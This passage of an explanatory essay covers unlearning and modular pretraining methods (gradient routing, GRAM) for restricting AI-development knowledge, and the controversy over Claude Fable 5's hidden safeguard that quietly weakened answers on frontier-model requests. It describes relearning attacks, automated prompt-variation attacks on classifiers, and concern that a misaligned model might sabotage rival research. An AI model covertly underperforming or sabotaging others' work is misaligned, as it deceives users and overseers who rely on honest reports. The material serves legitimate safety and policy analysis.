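That is surprising, because a filter can use the same labels. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to what they call absorption, in which the chosen part of the model also learns from related, unlabelled text. In another experiment, they made a model store what it learned about the word "California" in a single position of the residual stream. That position also came to represent "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had routed none of those words to it.

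An invented example shows how absorption could help with AI development. Suppose a model predicts some fact about optimisers by adding a contribution c from its general weights to a contribution m from a removable part. Both start at 0, and the prediction is perfect when c + m = 1. Labelled machine-learning papers train only the removable part and bring m to 0.8. The model then meets the same fact in unlabelled code for a weather model, and both parts learn from it. The remaining error is 0.2, and each part makes up half of it, so deleting the removable part leaves c = 0.1. A filter would have dropped the papers but kept the unlabelled weather code, and a model trained on the filtered data could have learned the whole fact from that code, ending with c = 1.

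This works only if the removable part responds to the code as it does to the papers. If it responds only to academic prose, the general weights will learn from the code as usual.

A variant called Selective Gradient Masking followed in December 2025. It reserves some weights for the subject to be removed and updates only those weights when training on text labelled as belonging to that subject. Its developers used it to remove one language from a model trained on two, and biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, it balanced forgetting and retention better than filtering or an earlier form of gradient routing. Restoring the removed knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after RMU, but RMU is so easy to reverse that this may still be a short training run.

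### GRAM

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Most of them work at the technology company AE Studio, and they collaborated with Anthropic. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds small groups of neurons, called modules, to every layer of a transformer, with one module per restricted subject. If h is the input to a layer's neurons, their output is

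E₀(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h),

where E₀ stands for the ordinary neurons, E₁ to E₄ for the modules, and each m is 1 when its module is on and 0 when it is off.

The subject of each batch of text determines which weights learn from it:

- On general text, the ordinary weights always learn. In some batches, a randomly chosen module is also on and learns with them, so that the model gets used to working with or without it.
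- On virology text, the virology module is on and always learns. The ordinary weights help with the prediction but learn from only a fraction of these batches. The other modules are off.

After training, the developer can delete the virology module or set its m to 0, and the model loses whatever only that module had learned. With four modules that can each be on or off, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations, while filtering would need a separate run for each.

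Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simpler account, in which only the virology module learns from virology text. In the main experiment, the ordinary weights also learned from about half of the virology batches. Letting them learn from more of these batches makes the model better at virology when the module is on, but leaves more virology knowledge behind when the developer deletes the module.

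### How GRAM compares with filtering and unlearning

Roland and colleagues measure performance with a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the text and record its prediction error throughout training. If another model's final error matches the ordinary model's error 60% of the way through training, its compute ratio is 0.6. A ratio of 1 means the two models predict the text equally well.

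They first trained models with 26 million weights on children's stories and tried to remove some of the topics. The table shows average compute ratios. Those in the last column were measured after a short attempt to retrain the models on the missing topics. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a finished model as uncertain as possible about the next token in text it is meant to forget. The LoRA version starts with a model trained only on general stories and adds a small trained module for each topic.

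| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA add-ons | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering in every column, but retraining brought back almost everything that MaxEnt had suppressed. Even filtering leaves a ratio of 0.78, because predicting a story about aliens mostly requires knowing English.

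In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a GRAM module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as never training on that subject, and general performance stayed close to the ordinary model's. Fine-tuning again reversed most of what MaxEnt had done.

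The LoRA add-ons did about as well as GRAM here, and they are simpler. A developer could pretrain a model without AI-development text, teach the subject to an add-on, and keep the add-on for its own researchers. GRAM had the advantage when several modules were switched on at once. Its modules worked well together even though the model had never trained with all of them on, whereas switching on several LoRA add-ons made predictions worse in every subject.

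GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data, the average ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. The other two methods had to treat unlabelled virology as general text, while GRAM trained on it with every module on. Absorption would explain the difference, but Roland and colleagues haven't confirmed this. They also list the effect of non-random labelling errors as an open question. Errors in labelling AI-development text probably wouldn't be random, since a labeller would tend to miss the same code and logs as a filter.

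### A small relearning test

Roland and colleagues tested whether removed knowledge would return by fine-tuning each model on 512 passages about the removed subject, roughly half a million tokens. They allowed up to 200 passes over this text and kept the best result. GRAM resisted this fine-tuning about as well as filtering did.

Half a million tokens is about 50 papers, at 10,000 tokens each. The attack on EleutherAI's filtered models used almost 600 times as much text. Roland and colleagues say that their test represents a limited attacker, and that even filtered models should partly recover with much more text or computing. The test is good evidence that deleting a module leaves little more knowledge in the weights than filtering does, but it doesn't show that someone couldn't restore the knowledge by downloading a year of machine-learning papers and training the model on them.

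They then trained GRAM models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, increasing the training text in proportion. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. Larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects and recovered less after retraining.

The test's design explains part of the second trend. The attacker always had half a million tokens, while the text on each subject grew from about 2.4 million tokens for the smallest model to about 250 million for the largest. The attacker's share of that text therefore fell from 22% to 0.2%, so recovery should have looked harder even if larger models were no more resistant. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. Roland and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. GRAM's 5-billion-weight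 model did unexpectedly well on virology when it was supposed to keep that knowledge, and they attribute this to its settings.

### Lisp as a stand-in for a private codebase

The specialised code in these experiments was Lisp, a programming language that is rare in public code. Roland and colleagues used it to represent a niche or private codebase, such as a company's internal code. This makes it the closest of the four subjects to AI development, particularly to a laboratory's unpublished engineering practice.

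Restricting access to AI-development knowledge is still a long way off. Lisp looks different from other languages, so anyone can label it by file type. Code for training neural networks is mostly Python, which the model also needs for other tasks. A model can also get much better at predicting Lisp just by learning its syntax, whereas the valuable part of a laboratory's code is what its engineers learned from failed runs.

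The general text included ordinary code and a broad sample of arXiv papers. The models therefore almost certainly learned something about machine learning from it, and no module was meant to hold that knowledge. To confine AI-development knowledge, a developer would have to label the relevant papers and code and route them to their own module.

The overlap between AI development and statistics would be as much of a problem for GRAM as for a filter, because the ordinary weights would learn from a statistics textbook whatever the two subjects share. Anthropic acknowledges that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

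Later training could also spread the knowledge beyond the module. Roland and colleagues don't know how teaching a GRAM model to follow instructions would affect the separation, and they measured only how well the models predict text, not whether the models could do a task. If a developer trains the finished model on programming tasks and updates every weight, the ordinary weights may acquire the debugging skills that the module was supposed to contain.

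GRAM had not been used in any production model when Anthropic described it in July 2026, and Anthropic was "not sure it ever will be". If Anthropic did use it, it would need to store an AI-development module separately from the rest of the model, because a thief who copied both would have the complete model. A developer releasing a model's weights publicly would have to delete the module first.

### The Claude Fable 5 restriction

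Anthropic has tried limiting a model's help with AI development while leaving the knowledge in its weights. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners and Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but more safeguards, to the public. When a request about hacking or biology triggered a safeguard, it went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Fable notified the user.

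The original system card, a 319-page safety document, also described a safeguard that Anthropic had left out of its launch announcement. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a forum post written the next day, reproduces the passage in full. The safeguard covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure or specialised processors for machine learning. Fable would still answer these requests, but less effectively and without users knowing.

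Anthropic named three ways to weaken the answers. It could change the prompt before the model read it, use steering vectors to push the model's activations in a chosen direction while it ran, or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

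These measures leave the knowledge in the model, so they aren't unlearning. Mythos and Fable share the same weights, so anyone using Mythos without the restriction could get the knowledge that Fable withheld from a customer. Steering is the closest of these measures to an unlearning method like RMU, since both disrupt a model's processing when a particular subject comes up. But RMU trains the disruption into the weights, while Anthropic applied it from outside, where Anthropic or anyone who stole the weights could switch it off at any time.

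### The criticism and the reversal

Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way to the best models for his work. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that the policy would hold back people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton told reporters that the safeguard had met with "uniform disdain" (Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions*).

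Much of the anger was about the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepts that Anthropic is entitled to use visible filters for hacking and biology, though he finds them frustrating, and calls the hidden restriction the damaging part. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics also feared academics couldn't benchmark the model or use it for public-interest AI research.

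Late on 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard could target requests more narrowly, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false alarms. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff".

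Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as amended on 11 June, describes the replacement. In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests go to the latest Opus model, and the user sees which model answered. Programmers who connect to Fable directly get a refusal with a reason and can choose to have Opus answer instead. The restriction covers the same subjects as before. Anyone who falls back to Opus still gets help from a capable model, so they lose only the extra help that Fable could have given.

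The change also meant more false alarms, which are hard to avoid when the targeted requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is about building frontier models, and a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of all other requests. Out of a million requests, it would flag 99 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so more than 90% of its flags would be mistakes. Anthropic estimated that the hidden version affected 0.03% of requests, or 300 in a million. By that estimate, at most 300 in a million could have been flagged by mistake, but the estimate doesn't show what share were. After the change, a commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reported being switched to Opus while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper.

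Anthropic kept the restriction in Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5. Its help page lists distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design and kernel development (writing the low-level programs that run on accelerators) among the tasks restricted in both models. The introduction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, describes a programme that gives vetted life scientists fewer restrictions and another planned for cybersecurity, but mentions none for AI researchers.

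### Arguments over secrecy

The security argument for hiding a safeguard is that attackers learn from feedback. Some automated attacks try thousands of variations on a prompt and keep those that a classifier doesn't flag. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that a slightly worse answer gives such an attack much less information than a clear notice does. But it also asks why, if hidden safeguards work better, Anthropic didn't hide the ones for hacking and biology, which seem more dangerous.

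Commenters disagreed about whether a determined rival would be fooled. One expected Chinese laboratories to work out the pattern within hours and treat weak answers as refusals. Another doubted this, because someone who has never seen the model's best work on a problem can't easily tell that an answer falls short of it. Rivals could at least test the model on problems they had already solved, and they would have known to check because Anthropic had published the policy.

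Honest users had more to lose. They couldn't report false alarms they never saw, so Anthropic would have had less information to correct its classifier. Outsiders also couldn't have noticed if the restriction gradually grew. According to the post, its author's colleagues in AI safety couldn't tell whether their own work would trigger the restriction, so they were reluctant to use Fable at all. If that reaction was common, the policy affected far more people than the 0.03% estimate suggests.

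Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* raises a broader objection. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic sets out how it wants the model to behave, which includes being open about any way in which it isn't helping fully. The hidden safeguard plausibly made the deployed system do the opposite without changing the constitution or the weights. A company could use the same technique to make a model less honest on a sensitive question, or for one political group, and outsiders would struggle to detect it. Forethought proposes that companies promise not to use undisclosed interventions of this kind and extend their published rules from the model to the whole system.

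Secret safeguards also create a safety problem particular to AI development. When Anthropic assessed how Fable could do harm, it considered whether a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers. If a company secretly weakens its model's work for rivals, a rival who notices oddly poor code can't tell whether the cause is a safeguard or misalignment, a confusion that a visible safeguard avoids.

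### Arguments over competition and the developer's own use

Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because Fable could speed up developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic most wants to stop people who ignore those terms. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a commentary on the release, considers it acceptable for Anthropic to refuse to help anyone else build frontier models, even if the motive is partly commercial, and criticises only the secrecy.

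Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the episode greatly strengthened the argument that laboratories exaggerate AI risks to justify monopolistic behaviour. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that if these models do speed up AI research, withholding that help from universities, open-source developers and smaller companies leaves power with the few who already have it. The author also notes that Anthropic's consumer terms could apply broadly, because they list training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models" under competing products.

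The restriction alone doesn't show which motive matters more, because a company worried about safety would block the same requests as one worried about competitors. The safety explanation would be more convincing if Anthropic vetted outside AI researchers and gave full access to those with good safeguards, including some at rival companies.

The exemption for Anthropic's own staff is harder to defend as a way of slowing AI development. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that the leading laboratory was using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would advance the frontier and widen its lead. Anthropic could reply that it needs the model for safety research and trusts its own precautions more than other people's. It also judged that the model remained well below its human engineers and had not caused a sustained doubling in the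 pace of its research. But a model can speed up engineers without replacing them, and a Claude model is likely to speed up the frontier most through Anthropic's own research.

Under the opposite proposal, published on Willison's blog, the laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. This would remove the leader's advantage, but it wouldn't stop progress. The second-placed laboratory could use the leader's model to build a better one and take the lead. It would then have to stop using its own top model for this research while a third laboratory caught up. The proposal also depends on the leader continuing to sell a model that helps its rivals overtake it.

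GRAM wouldn't remove the conflict of interest either, since a company can switch on its own AI-development module whenever it likes. But it might make promises easier to check. A company that promised, as Anthropic has, to wait before using a new model to improve later ones could keep the module off its research computers until the wait was over, and an outside evaluator could inspect the records of when it was loaded. That would be useful only if the model was a poor AI researcher without the module, which no experiment has tested yet.
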